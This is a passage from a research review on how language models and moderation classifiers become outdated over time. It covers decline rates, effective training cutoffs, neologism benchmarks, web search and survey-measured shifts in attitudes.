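| Main angle of a news article | 0.98 |
| Whether a name in a tweet is a person, place or organisation | 0.96 |
| Type of a scientific term | 0.67 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 |

The fastest decline is about thirty times as fast as the slowest. Both Twitter tasks use short, informal posts from roughly the same years, yet performance declines eight times as fast on one as on the other. Knowing that a classifier is used on social media posts is therefore not enough to estimate how quickly its performance will decline.

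The slope also treats tests on older and newer text alike, although a classifier in use is only applied to text newer than its training data. In the party task, training on 2020 tweets and testing on 2015 tweets lowered performance by 45.6 points, while training on 2015 tweets and testing on 2020 tweets lowered it by 29.6. The average of the two, divided by five years, is 7.5 points a year, close to the published 7.72. For someone who trained a classifier in 2015, the relevant figure would have been about 5.9 points a year.

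Some of the loss in the party task may not come from changes in vocabulary. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed, so a classifier that had learned to expect Republicans would have been wrong more often. The right label for similar tweets probably changed too. A tweet attacking the president most likely came from a Republican in 2015, when Barack Obama was in office, and from a Democrat in 2020, when Donald Trump was. That would be label drift, but Luu and colleagues consider the two kinds of change hard to separate and do not try to.

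In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) gave every year the same mix of labels so that changes in the mix would not affect the results. They trained and tested classifiers on every combination of years in three collections covering between 6 and 19 years. Performance still fell as the gap between training and test years grew, though less for book reviews than for social media. The classifier that did best on text from its own year usually remained the best on later text. A test on current text can therefore help a developer choose between designs, but it won't show how long the chosen one will stay accurate.

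### One model for each year of the web

Thomas and colleagues applied the excess-loss design to three collections of web text that developers use for pretraining, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which together cover 2013 to 2025. For each year in each collection, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens, then tested it on the other years.

Excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training text and the test text. It was also higher when a model was trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than when the order was reversed. This asymmetry is consistent with later writing still mentioning earlier people and events. The party task showed the opposite asymmetry, with the 2020 classifier doing worse on earlier text than the 2015 classifier did on later text.

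A smooth decline on web text may come from changes in which pages are collected rather than changes in how people write. Thomas and colleagues group the text by the year of the crawl, when software collected the pages from the web. In 2017 Common Crawl, the organisation whose crawls supply all three collections, began adding pages within two links of the million most popular websites. That year the number of different sites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two, and all three showed their sharpest change in subject matter.

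Excess loss, which compares an old model with an up-to-date one, removes differences in difficulty that affect both models equally, but it counts new kinds of website in the crawl as ageing in the model. A model trained on the 2016 crawl has seen fewer kinds of website than one trained on the 2018 crawl, so it does worse on the 2018 crawl even if nobody has changed their vocabulary.

AI-written text is a separate problem at the end of the period. A detector for such text gave steady results on FineWeb and Nemotron until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and sharply higher ones afterwards. AI-written text cannot explain the changes that began before 2022, though it may have sped up the later ones. Thomas and colleagues also checked whether the filters that select pages for the collections had changed. The filters' quality scores stayed nearly constant in FineWeb and DCLM, and the mix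 of quality levels in Nemotron shifted noticeably only in the last two years.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A decay curve also needs a starting date. The stated training cutoff may be too late, because much of a model's training text may be considerably older. *Dated Data* introduces the "effective cutoff" of a source, which is the date of the version the model matches best, and estimates it from perplexity.

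"Dated Data" collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. It measured each model's perplexity on every version and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff. The RedPajama models had the lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, although their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the training data were versions from before 2023, and most of these were copies that web crawls had picked up elsewhere.

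Older models trained on the Pile, a collection of text, had effective cutoffs close to their stated date of March 2020. The Pile's developers had included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, which outweighed stray copies of older versions. When other developers removed duplicates from the Pile, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

The choice of cutoff date can change the estimated rate of decline. Suppose that in spring 2025 an up-to-date model beats one of these models by 12 points on some task. The old model has lost 6 points a year if the decline is counted from spring 2023, but just over 2 if it is counted from the middle of 2019. Neither date is right for everything the model knows, because the effective cutoff varies by source. Newspapers seldom rewrite articles after publication, and perplexity on *New York Times* articles began to rise in early 2020, when the crawls in the Pile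 end. Forum slang could have another effective cutoff, which tests on Wikipedia articles would not show.

Old pages in new crawls also affect the models that Thomas and colleagues trained on single years. If the 2022 crawl contains many pages written in 2016, the 2022 model was trained on 2016 text, but the 2016 model was not trained on any text from 2022. This would make the difference between neighbouring years look smaller than it is and add to the apparent advantage of newer models on older text.

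### Twelve dated test sets

Nobody can retrain a commercial model on a chosen year, so tests of such models usually follow one model across questions of different dates. Thomas and colleagues did this with twelve sets of dated test questions:

| Field | Tasks | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Answering questions; assigning subject headings; labelling the parts of an abstract; summarising within a set length | 2010–2025 |
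| Science | Predicting citations; sorting papers by subject | 2007–2025 |
| Computer security | Finding the cause of a software flaw; rating its severity | 2017–2025 |
| Law and patents | Matching legal citations; classifying patents | 2006–2024 |
| Finance | Answering questions about company reports | 1999–2019 |
| News | Answering factual questions | 2007–2020 |

They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol and Luna, on two of these tasks. On questions from later years, scores fell for predicting scientific citations and rose for the news. The news questions end in 2020 and GPT-5.6 came out in 2026, so the rise cannot be an effect of the models aging. The models may have seen more text about recent events than about those of 2007.

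The fall in citation task scores could likewise come from the test. Models have to choose among the papers an article cites, so the task gets harder if reference lists grow. Most of the test years are also well before the model's release, and a decline between 2012 and 2020 is not a decline after a cutoff. The same caution applies to a test outside the twelve, in which Thomas and colleagues asked two Gemma 3 models to tell true Reddit posts from fake ones. Scores rose substantially between 2012 and 2019, although all the posts predate the models' August 2024 cutoff.

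These trends still matter to anyone who relies on test scores. Developers often average a model's results over questions from many years. If the yearly scores are 70, 68, 66, 64 and 62, the average is 66, but next year's score is more likely to be around 60. Thomas and colleagues checked how much this matters with 13 openly available models, six of which they also ran in a mode that reasons before answering, for 19 in all. They used earlier results to predict each model's next score on the twelve test sets:

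| Basis of the forecast | Average error for the next year, in points | Average error for the next month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Latest score only | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

For yearly forecasts, using the latest score achieved nearly all of the possible gain. For monthly forecasts, where scores vary more, Chronos-2 had a clear advantage. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems published between 2023 and 2025, using the latest month's score instead of the full average cut the error by 45%. The error fell by 49% when Thomas and colleagues forecast only months after each model's cutoff, so the benefit does not depend on problems a model might have memorised.

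Old scores can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. When models sorted papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the best average over all earlier results in each of the eleven years tested, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B performed best in ten of them. With yearly data, forecasts that took recency into account roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy. With monthly data, using only the latest score produced a smaller forecasting error than using the full average, but led to worse choices. Most of the reduction in error came from ups and downs shared by all the models, which don't affect their ranking.

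A team that runs a safety classifier can use these results by giving more weight to the classifier's performance on last month's comments than to its performance over the past five years. The forecasts do not show why a score is changing, because they work equally well whether the classifier is becoming outdated, the comments are becoming harder or the base rate has changed.

### Do newer models decline faster?

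Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, concluded that newer and more powerful models start out more accurate but decline faster. Their benchmark, FreshBench, uses 2,769 questions from the forecasting website Good Judgment Open, such as what a president's approval rating will be on a certain day. They compared each model's accuracy on questions from before and after its release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 63% to 35% and GPT-4o from 62% to 39%, while the small Llama 2 7B stayed at about 27%. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, repeats the conclusion as background.

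The individual results are less uniform than the conclusion. Baichuan-13B-Chat, a small model from 2023, had the largest relative drop in accuracy, from 52% to 23%. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, one of the newest and largest models in the comparison, each lost less than a fifth of their accuracy. A model whose accuracy is already close to chance has little to lose, which makes weak models look stable.

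A more basic problem is that a model may have read the answers to pre-release questions during training, so answering them isn't really forecasting. A more powerful model probably remembers more of those answers, so its accuracy can fall further on questions whose answers it has never seen. This comparison can't distinguish faster decline from better memory.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that even a vague memory of an outcome can greatly reduce a model's measured error. They score a forecast by (P − Y)², where P is the predicted probability and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, the error is multiplied by (1 − w)². With w = 0.5, the error falls by three-quarters.

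Zhang and Stadie also prove that researchers cannot separate the effect of memorised answers from the effects of the model's skill and its legitimate knowledge of the period around its cutoff using only the model's forecasts and the outcomes. Collecting more questions does not help. Researchers need something more, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the answers, or a cutoff date known well enough to look for a sudden jump there.

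Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They measured how much each model improved on the forecasts of a human crowd, and four of the five did better on the older questions. They attribute this to the models' knowledge becoming stale. Models can therefore decline after their cutoffs without any loss of memorised answers, but this comparison does not show that newer models decline faster.

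FreshBench's second test measures how well models predict newly published text. Of the 31 models listed, 17 did slightly better on average on BBC news from after their release than on news from the six months before it. The three Llama 2 models, which were released together, all improved by 7–8% after three months and were about 3% worse than their starting point after six. A model with fixed weights cannot become more up to date, so these changes probably came from differences between the articles. Zhu and colleagues sampled only 50 articles every three months, and they had no models trained on the test months for comparison, which would have removed much of this variation.

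Zhu and colleagues also use a model's release date as its cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues point out that the release date of a model with public weights is only the latest date its training could have ended. Two models released on the same day may have finished training many months apart. Together, these problems leave the claim that newer models decline faster unproven. The only well-controlled comparison of model sizes here, by Lazaridou and colleagues, found no difference in the rate of decline.

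The way questions are written can determine whether a decline appears. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics and physics papers published between May 2023 and June 2025. When a language model turned the papers' theorems into multi-step problems, eight models did slightly better on papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.19 points on average. When the researchers instead blanked out words in the papers' abstracts, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff. The drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on one set of papers and 0.7 to 2.3 points for three others on a second set. A model can fill in a blank more easily if it has seen the sentence before, but solving the rewritten problems mostly requires reasoning.

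### New facts and new language

Much of the decline these tests measure is in factual knowledge. A model that names the previous prime minister may still understand every word of the question. Lazaridou and colleagues asked models 438 questions about who held government posts in eleven countries in 2019. Accuracy fell substantially as they moved the training cutoff back from 2019 towards 2012. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) reports a similarly smooth decline on questions generated from daily news.

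When the answer is in the text, an old model can do as well as a new one. Lazaridou and colleagues gave models news articles from 2009 and questions about them. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both scored an F1 of 0.47. The training cutoffs were only a year apart, but the result fits the model's ability to copy new words from earlier in a document.

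Comment moderation falls somewhere between these two tests. The model can read the whole comment, but people who use a new insult rarely explain it. For example, "What a gammon!" contains no explanation that a model could use to work out that the word is abusive.

None of the twelve test sets used by Thomas and colleagues measures knowledge of slang or social norms. They come from science, medicine, law, patents, finance, computer security and news, where writers mostly use standard language. Their labels also record facts that do not depend on later opinion, such as whether a court decision cites an earlier case. The party task used by Luu and colleagues comes closer to the language of political argument, but its labels also record a fact about the author rather than a judgment of the tweet.

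Luu and colleagues suggest that labels for controversy and social norms may also be sensitive to time, and that labels added long after a text was written may be anachronistic. Their study could not detect this because it used one set of labels for each text.

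## What models know about words newer than their training

A neologism is a new word or phrase, or an old word with a new meaning. A model can recall what a neologism means without context if the word appeared often enough in its training text. It can also infer the meaning from a sentence that uses the word. And it can choose the right word to fill a gap in a sentence, which may only require noticing that the other options fit worse. A person who has never met "doomscrolling" (reading bad news online for hours) could not define it, but might work it out from "I was doomscrolling until two and now I'm scared of everything". If the word were missing from that sentence, the same person would easily choose it over "gardening" or "refinancing".

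Tests of these abilities give very different scores for the same model. For moderation, inferring a word's meaning from context usually matters most, because a classifier processes whole comments and seldom single words.

### Finding and dating 4,271 Korean words

Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, tested all these abilities in 21 models and split the results at each model's training cutoff. This required many neologisms with known dates. They took 2,954 of their 4,271 words from Korean books about neologisms, including annual surveys of newspaper language. They collected the other 1,317 with software, to include informal words that newspapers miss.

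The software searched 12.8 million documents, including news articles, chat messages, video comments and transcribed conversations, for unknown forms, common word-building patterns and phrases such as "the neologism X". It found 3.9 million candidates, many of them names and typos. A ranking program trained on known neologisms selected the 2,000 most promising. The researchers removed words already found in dictionaries or older texts, then used a language model to classify whether each remaining word was new in Korean at the time, based on dated examples. They used another company's model to recheck the doubtful classifications and some of the confident ones. This search added 239 words to the final list, and a similar search of news, blogs, question-and-answer pages and YouTube added 1,078. A Korean-language expert accepted 95.5% of a sample of 200.

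Each word's date is its first attestation, the earliest use the researchers could find. Where lexicographers had dated the same word, the two dates were within a year of each other 90% of the time. But a first attestation is only a rough guide to when a word became common. People may have used a word before its first attestation, so some words dated after a model's cutoff were probably in its training text. Other words stayed rare for years after their first attestation, so a model had little chance to learn them even though they predate its cutoff. Both errors make the gap between older and newer words look smaller than it is.

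### Recall, inference and multiple choice

In the recall test, the model saw only the word and had to define it in one sentence. In the inference test, it also saw one real sentence containing the word. The instructions let the model answer "don't know", which counted as wrong. A language model from a different company marked each definition as exact, partial or wrong, and the table counts only exact definitions. In the multiple-choice test, the model chose from four words to fill a gap in a sentence. The wrong options were a neologism formed in the same way, a candidate rejected during collection and a near-synonym that didn't suit the context.

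| Test | Average of 13 proprietary models, before → after cutoff | GPT-5.6 Sol, before → after cutoff | Average of 8 open-weight models, before → after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition from the word alone | 34.7% → 11.1% | 57.5% → 19.5% | 11.1% → 1.1% |
| Definition with one usage | 51.7% → 31.2% | 70.0% → 41.5% | 31.4% → 15.3% |
| Multiple choice | 91.1% → 83.3% | 97.8% → 100% | 76.5% → 59.8% |

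For the proprietary models, which are available only as an online service, recall was about two-thirds lower for words from after the cutoff. When the models were given one example of the word in use, the score was 40% lower, and in multiple choice it was 9% lower. The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did worse throughout, but they were small, with at most 33 billion parameters.

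GPT-5.6 Sol has a cutoff of February 2026, so few words in the collection are newer. Its scores after the cutoff come from 82 words for recall, 53 for the test with a usage and only 22 for multiple choice, where it scored perfectly. The 95% interval around its 41.5% score with a usage extends about 13 points in each direction. The fall in recall from 57.5% to 19.5% is much too large to be due to chance.

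Multiple-choice questions make models look more knowledgeable than they are. Random guessing would earn 25%, so a model that scored 83.3% by guessing whenever it didn't know the answer would have known only 78% of the answers. But a model can also rule out the wrong options without understanding the right one. The proprietary models chose correctly for 85.9% of the words they had failed to define when given only the word.

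The definitions models give after seeing a word used in a sentence are better evidence that they can infer its meaning. Of the words the proprietary models could not define without context, one sentence let them exactly define 39.8% of the older words and 25.8% of the newer ones. Of the unknown words that appeared in both the usage and multiple-choice tests, the models defined 37.5% exactly and 70.5% either exactly or partially. A partial definition describes something related but gets the word's scope, focus or referent wrong. It can still sometimes be good enough for a moderation decision.

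The gain from context is less certain than the fall in recall because it depends more on the judging model. The judging model agreed with a human rater on 91% of the definitions written from the word alone, but only 72% of those written with an example of the word in use.

Models define some post-cutoff words correctly by working out the meaning from the parts rather than recalling it, since many Korean neologisms combine familiar words. The proprietary models defined 19.5% of the post-cutoff words whose parts made the meaning clear, but only 1.9% of the most opaque ones. Slang is harder to work out this way because about half of the colloquial words in the collection are blends or abbreviations, such as "gapbunssa" (a sudden awkward silence), which keeps one syllable from each of three words. Given only the word, the models defined 27% of colloquial words and 37% of institutional terms.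 A usage sentence raised these figures by about 20 and 13 points, respectively.

### The shortfall begins before the cutoff

Recall declines well before a model's stated cutoff. These are the percentages of words that three OpenAI models could define from the word alone, for the words that Kim and colleagues collected with software:

| Year of first attestation | Number of words | GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) | GPT-5 (cutoff September 2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol (cutoff February 2026) |
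|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 37 | 65 | 69 |
| 2021 | 59 | 15 | 58 | 64 |
| 2022 | 68 | 7 | 46 | 56 |
| 2023 | 72 | 17 | 35 | 56 |
| 2024 | 98 | 8 | 28 | 57 |
| 2025 | 183 | 3 | 23 | 42 |
| 2026 | 153 | 4 | 24 | 26 |

GPT-5 defined 65% of the words from 2020 but only 35% of those from 2023, although its training text ran well into 2024. People keep writing about a word for years after it first appears, so a model's training text contains less about words from the previous year than about words from five years earlier. Later models defined more of the 2023 words, rising from 17% for GPT-4o to 35% for GPT-5 and 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

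Kim and colleagues followed five models year by year and found that each could define only 13–30% of the words from its own cutoff year. They present this range as holding regardless of a model's overall ability. Across all twelve models with a documented cutoff, however, the range is wider, from 0.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 30% for Gemini 3 Flash. Solar Pro 4, released in August 2026, defined 1.1%. Training data also covers more of the cutoff year for some models than for others. GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff was in February 2026, and GPT-5's was in September 2024.

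The safer conclusion is that no model in the comparison knew more than about 30% of the words from its cutoff year. A developer who chooses a model because its cutoff is only a few months old should still expect it not to know most of the recently coined words.

### Rare words and unfamiliar communities

New words are usually rare, and a model may fail to learn a rare word however old it is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *KoNeoBench*, tested nine models on 1,785 neologisms from Korean newspapers, first recorded between 2020 and 2024. Most of the models came out after most of the words, yet their definitions averaged only 5.93 out of 10 when they saw the word alone and 7.18 when they also saw an example. Scores were lower for newer words, but the drop was smaller with an example. Lee and colleagues argue that training cutoffs cannot fully explain these results and that rarity probably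 contributes.

Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence by counting how often each word appeared in their own documents up to a model's cutoff. Words less than two years old at the cutoff had a median of 6 mentions, compared with 14 for words at least five years old. When the researchers analysed age and mentions together, each extra year of age was associated with 3.5 points more recall, and each one-unit increase in the logarithm of mentions with 5.5 points more. Age and mentions therefore both seem to matter, although the researchers did not count mentions in any model's actual training data.

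Both Korean studies took many of their words from the same annual newspaper surveys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Their multiple-choice results also differ sharply. GPT-5.4, the best model in KoNeoBench, chose the right word 66% of the time. In KoAGE, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 90% on words from before its training cutoff and 78% on later ones. The wrong options probably explain much of the difference. KoNeoBench included a closely related neologism among the five choices, which accounted for most of the models' mistakes. For KoAGE, a second model checked that no wrong option fitted the gap.

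A model can also miss words because its training text contained too little from the people who use them. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese neologisms. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, defined 67.7% of them, and GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%. Three native speakers who knew Chinese internet slang averaged 85.6% on a sample. The gap between the two models was wider on abbreviations made from the initials of romanised Chinese words, where Kimi-K2.5 defined 77% and GPT-5.1 defined 47%. Zhao and colleagues did not split the results by training cutoff, so they cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity with Chinese internet culture from that of outdated training data.

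Context helped here as well. Without it, GPT-5.1, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 all failed to define 1,058 of the words. With one example sentence per word, the models could define 37% to 50% of these, and with three examples, 53% to 67%. A language model had written the sentences from the correct definitions, so they may reveal more about the meaning than ordinary posts do.

Chinese internet users also disguise words by replacing them with others that sound similar. "River crab", for example, stands for "harmony", a euphemism for censorship. DeepSeek-V3.2 explained this correctly, but when Zhao and colleagues asked it for the original word, it answered "delete". Even Kimi-K2.5 failed to restore 28% of the Chinese sound-alikes it could describe. This would be a problem for a filter that converts disguised words to their usual spelling before checking them against a list of banned terms, but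 not for a model that judges the meaning directly.

### Old words with new meanings

Both Korean benchmarks leave out existing words that have gained a new meaning, because it is hard to date the first use of a new sense. In CNeo-Bench, GPT-5.1 could define 55% of such words. One is "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. When GPT-5.1 had to find the one sentence out of four that used the new meaning, it was right 96% of the time. But the other three sentences all used the old meaning, so the model only had to spot the odd one out, and it wouldn't have those sentences for comparison when reading a forum comment.

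*NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024), an earlier English benchmark, contains 2,505 neologisms, mostly from 2020 to 2023. Models with later cutoffs did better. Models gave the fewest correct definitions for old words with new meanings, because they tended to give the familiar sense. One model described an "angel shot" as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, an error that would be dangerous in practice because a customer who orders one is telling the bartender that they are not safe.

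Zheng and colleagues also showed that a model can know a word and still fail to use that knowledge. They asked translation systems and language models to translate 100 English sentences containing neologisms into Chinese. The commercial systems translated 34–47% correctly, and 67–73% after the researchers replaced the neologism with an ordinary word that fitted the sentence. GPT-4 passed three tests of knowledge for 64 of the words, but correctly translated only 53% of the sentences containing them. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current translation. In moderation, a model might still define an insult correctly when asked but overlook it in a long comment.

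### What web search adds

Developers can let a model look up unfamiliar words. Kim and colleagues tried this with three models, using words from after each one's cutoff:

| What the model had to go on | GPT-5.6 Sol (53 words) | Claude Sonnet 5 (55 words) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (46 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 23% exact, 15% partial | 11% exact, 15% partial | 15% exact, 7% partial |
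| One usage | 42% exact, 28% partial | 42% exact, 27% partial | 17% exact, 26% partial |
| Web search | 70% exact, 23% partial | 65% exact, 20% partial | 52% exact, 17% partial |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 23% on the word alone in this comparison, rather than 19.5%, because the comparison covers only words with a usage sentence. With search, it failed to give even a partial definition for 7% of the words, compared with 30% with only the usage sentence. Search and context can also complement each other. Among 46 words newer than all three cutoffs, there were nine that no model could define exactly by searching, but at least one model had defined two of those nine from the usage sentence.

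These results probably overstate how well web search works for new words. The researchers had found many of the newest words through search results and YouTube, so information about them was already online. A word that has spread only in private chats or a small forum may have no page explaining it. Search also helps only when the model uses it. A model may look up an unfamiliar string of letters, but it is probably less likely to look up a familiar phrase such as "angel shot".

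### Whether test scores predict usefulness

A correct definition may still not be much help to a person. Ki, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, studied 234 non-native English speakers who read social media posts containing eight neologisms. Each participant received one kind of help, or none, and then used each word in a message to an imaginary friend. Native speakers rated how appropriately the messages used the words, on a scale from 1 to 10:

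| Help received | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 6.44 |
| Definition by GPT-4.1 | 6.93 |
| The post rewritten in simpler English by GPT-4.1 | 7.06 |
| Online dictionary page | 7.28 |
| Explanation of meaning and usage by GPT-4.1 | 7.43 |

Only the explanation and the dictionary page were significantly better than no help. Separate annotators had rated GPT-4.1's definitions as highly accurate for six of the eight words, so wrong definitions alone do not explain the lack of a clear benefit. Participants who got explanations valued the notes on tone, audience and context, which definition tests do not measure.

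The study used only one model to produce the help, so it cannot show whether a model with a higher benchmark score would help people more. The simplified posts made participants more confident without significantly improving their ratings, which suggests that people are poor at noticing when the help falls short. A fluent but wrong answer could similarly mislead a human moderator who asks a model about an unfamiliar word.

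Ki and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the messages. It gave higher scores than the native speakers, averaging 7.88 for appropriate use compared with their 7.04. It agreed with them about the best and worst of the five kinds of help, but ranked definitions second, while they ranked them fourth. All four neologism benchmarks use language models to mark definitions. This is easier than rating someone's writing because the model can compare each answer with a correct definition, but the marking is still imperfect. Zhao and colleagues found 95% agreement with human markers. Lee and colleagues found that the model's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with an expert's and were slightly higher.

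### When an unknown word changes a verdict

An unknown word leads to a wrong verdict only if the context does not reveal enough of its meaning. The model may not even need the exact meaning, as long as every plausible one leads to the same decision. If m stands for a possible meaning of the word, then:

P(harmful | message) = Σ P(m | message) × P(harmful | message, m)

The sum is over all possible meanings. A model with outdated training may get the first factor wrong, but the error matters only if the second factor differs between meanings.

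Suppose a school uses a model to alert a counsellor to messages from students who may be about to lose control. One student writes, "I was doomscrolling until 2 a.m. and overslept." A model that hasn't learned the word might assign equal probability to two meanings, reading the news and playing a game. If the chance that the message needs attention is 1% under either meaning, the model's overall estimate is also 1%, and it correctly sends no alert.

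Another student writes, "I'm going to crash out after school tomorrow." "Crash out" can mean to fall asleep, but also to have a meltdown. Suppose the chance that the message needs attention is 1% under the first meaning and 40% under the second, and that the school sends an alert at 20%. The following probabilities are invented:

| Model | Probability of "fall asleep" | Probability of "have a meltdown" | Chance that the message needs attention |
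|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9% |
| Up to date | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.1% |

The outdated model misreads the student's use of "crash out" to mean having a meltdown, though it might have worked out this newer meaning if the student had added "if he says one more word to me". In the study by Ki and colleagues, GPT-4.1's dictionary-style definition of "crash out" was to fall asleep suddenly. But when it rewrote a post about a man "crashing out on twitter" over his college rejections, it correctly wrote that he was "having a meltdown".

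The KoAGE results allow a rough estimate of how often this could happen. Suppose the right verdict on 500 of every 100,000 comments depends on a word newer than the model's cutoff. Given one example of usage, GPT-5.6 Sol lacked even a partial definition for 30% of such words, which would put 150 verdicts at risk. If the model needs an exact definition, about 290 would be at risk. Some of those verdicts would still be right by chance.

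The true number on a forum could be higher or lower. Many of the usage sentences in KoAGE come from books and news articles, which probably give more clues to a word's meaning than a short insult does. But Kim and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, and more reasoning might help them interpret a word. The percentages may also differ in English. Korean abbreviations often keep only one syllable of each original word, which makes them hard to decode, and models usually see much more English than Korean in training. Kim and colleagues' collection software also worked on English news and Reddit comments, but they report model scores only for Korean.

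## How fast social attitudes change and how far models lag behind them

Even if a comment contains no unfamiliar words, a model can misjudge how people would react to it, because attitudes have changed since its training text was written. The best record of this norm drift comes from repeated surveys, in which pollsters ask new samples of the population the same question year after year. Depending on the question, opinion can barely move in thirty years or shift 25 points in one year.

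### Three questions put to Americans

The polling company Gallup has asked since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of American adults who say yes rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, an average of 1.7 points a year. The pace varied, however. Support climbed from 40% in May 2009 to 53% in May 2011, then slipped to 50% a year later (Gallup, 2026). Since 2023 it has fallen from 71% to 65%, mostly because of Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. Support among Democrats stayed at 87%.

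Opinion on abortion moved far more slowly for decades. According to Gallup (2026), 21% of Americans wanted abortion legal under any circumstances in April 1975, and 24% did in June 2005, a change smaller than the margin of error of a single poll. But opinion shifted towards legality immediately after someone leaked a draft of the Supreme Court decision that overturned the national right to abortion in May 2022, and Gallup reports that the shift has lasted. In May 2026, 33% wanted abortion legal under any circumstances.

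Gallup's yearly figures (2026) show that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2024, then fell to 30% a year later. Opinion had also swung before, with peaks of 65% in 1993 and 1995.

| Opinion | Period | Share holding it | Average change per year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriages should be legally valid | 1996–2022 | 27% → 71% | +1.7 |
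| | 2023–2026 | 71% → 65% | −2.0 |
| Abortion should be legal under any circumstances | 1975–2005 | 21% → 24% | +0.1 |
| Immigration should decrease | 2021–2024 | 31% → 55% | +8.0 |
| | 2024–2026 | 55% → 29% | −13.0 |

If a model gave one of these figures exactly at its cutoff and kept repeating it, two years later it would be off by 0.2 points at the old pace of change on abortion, by 3.4 points at the long-run pace on same-sex marriage, and by 26 points on immigration if its cutoff was in June 2024. The error can also shrink over time. A model that kept giving the 2021 figure for immigration would have been 24 points off in 2024 but only two points off in 2026.

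Reversals also make lag hard to measure. Support for same-sex marriage was 64% and rising in 2017, and 65% and falling in 2026. If a model answers 64% today, it is one point from the current figure, well within sampling error. But a researcher who measured lag by finding the year closest to the model's answer would pick 2017 and report a lag of nine years.

### What a survey captures

Surveys record answers to particular questions, and small changes in the interview can shift those answers as much as several years of norm drift. In May 2004, 42% of Gallup's respondents said that same-sex marriages should be valid, compared with 32% to 36% in four other Gallup polls between February and July of that year. Only the May interviewers had first asked other questions about gay rights and relations. The gap of six to ten points equals roughly four to six years of change at the long-run pace. Question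 order may not explain the whole gap, because results also varied among polls without the earlier questions, from 28% in March 2005 to 39% about six weeks later.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that 60% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, while Gallup found in May that 48% wanted it legal in all or most circumstances. Pew offers four answers at once. Gallup first asks whether abortion should be legal under any, certain or no circumstances, then asks the middle group whether they mean most circumstances or only a few. A researcher checking a model's answer of 60% would therefore find it exactly right using Pew's poll but 12 points too high using Gallup's.

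The wording of poll questions also becomes dated. Gallup asked about the morality of "homosexual behavior" until 2004 and "homosexual relations" from 2006 to 2008, and now asks about "gay or lesbian relations". The latest change probably did little to distort the trend, since acceptance was 48% in 2008 and 49% in 2009.

National averages hide large differences between groups. In 2026, 78% of Americans aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. The users of a particular forum may resemble neither group. A more serious limitation for moderation is that these questions concern laws and broad moral categories, while a moderator needs to know whether people would find a certain joke about a gay couple demeaning. Someone who opposes same-sex marriage may still find the joke cruel. Surveys also miss opinions that people hide from interviewers and reactions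 they don't notice in themselves.

### Placing countries on a map of values

Despite these faults, surveys give researchers something definite to compare a model with. The World Values Survey has polled national samples in seven waves since 1981, repeating many of the same questions. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) against its 1999–2023 results for 40 countries, each surveyed at least three times.

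They chose ten indicators, including how important God is in people's lives, whether abortion and homosexuality can be justified, whether most people can be trusted and which qualities children should learn at home. The answers determine a country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists use to summarise national values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival", a concern with economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which covers tolerance, equality and participation. Each coordinate is an average over several items:

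coordinate = average of ± (country's mean answer − overall mean) ÷ standard deviation

Each item's sign is chosen so that a higher score always means more secular or more self-expressive. For example, people rate whether homosexuality can be justified on a scale from 1 to 10, with an overall mean of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 3.21. If a country's mean rises from 4 to 5, its score on that item rises by 1 ÷ 3.21 = 0.31. The self-expression axis averages five items, so the country's score on that axis rises by 0.06.

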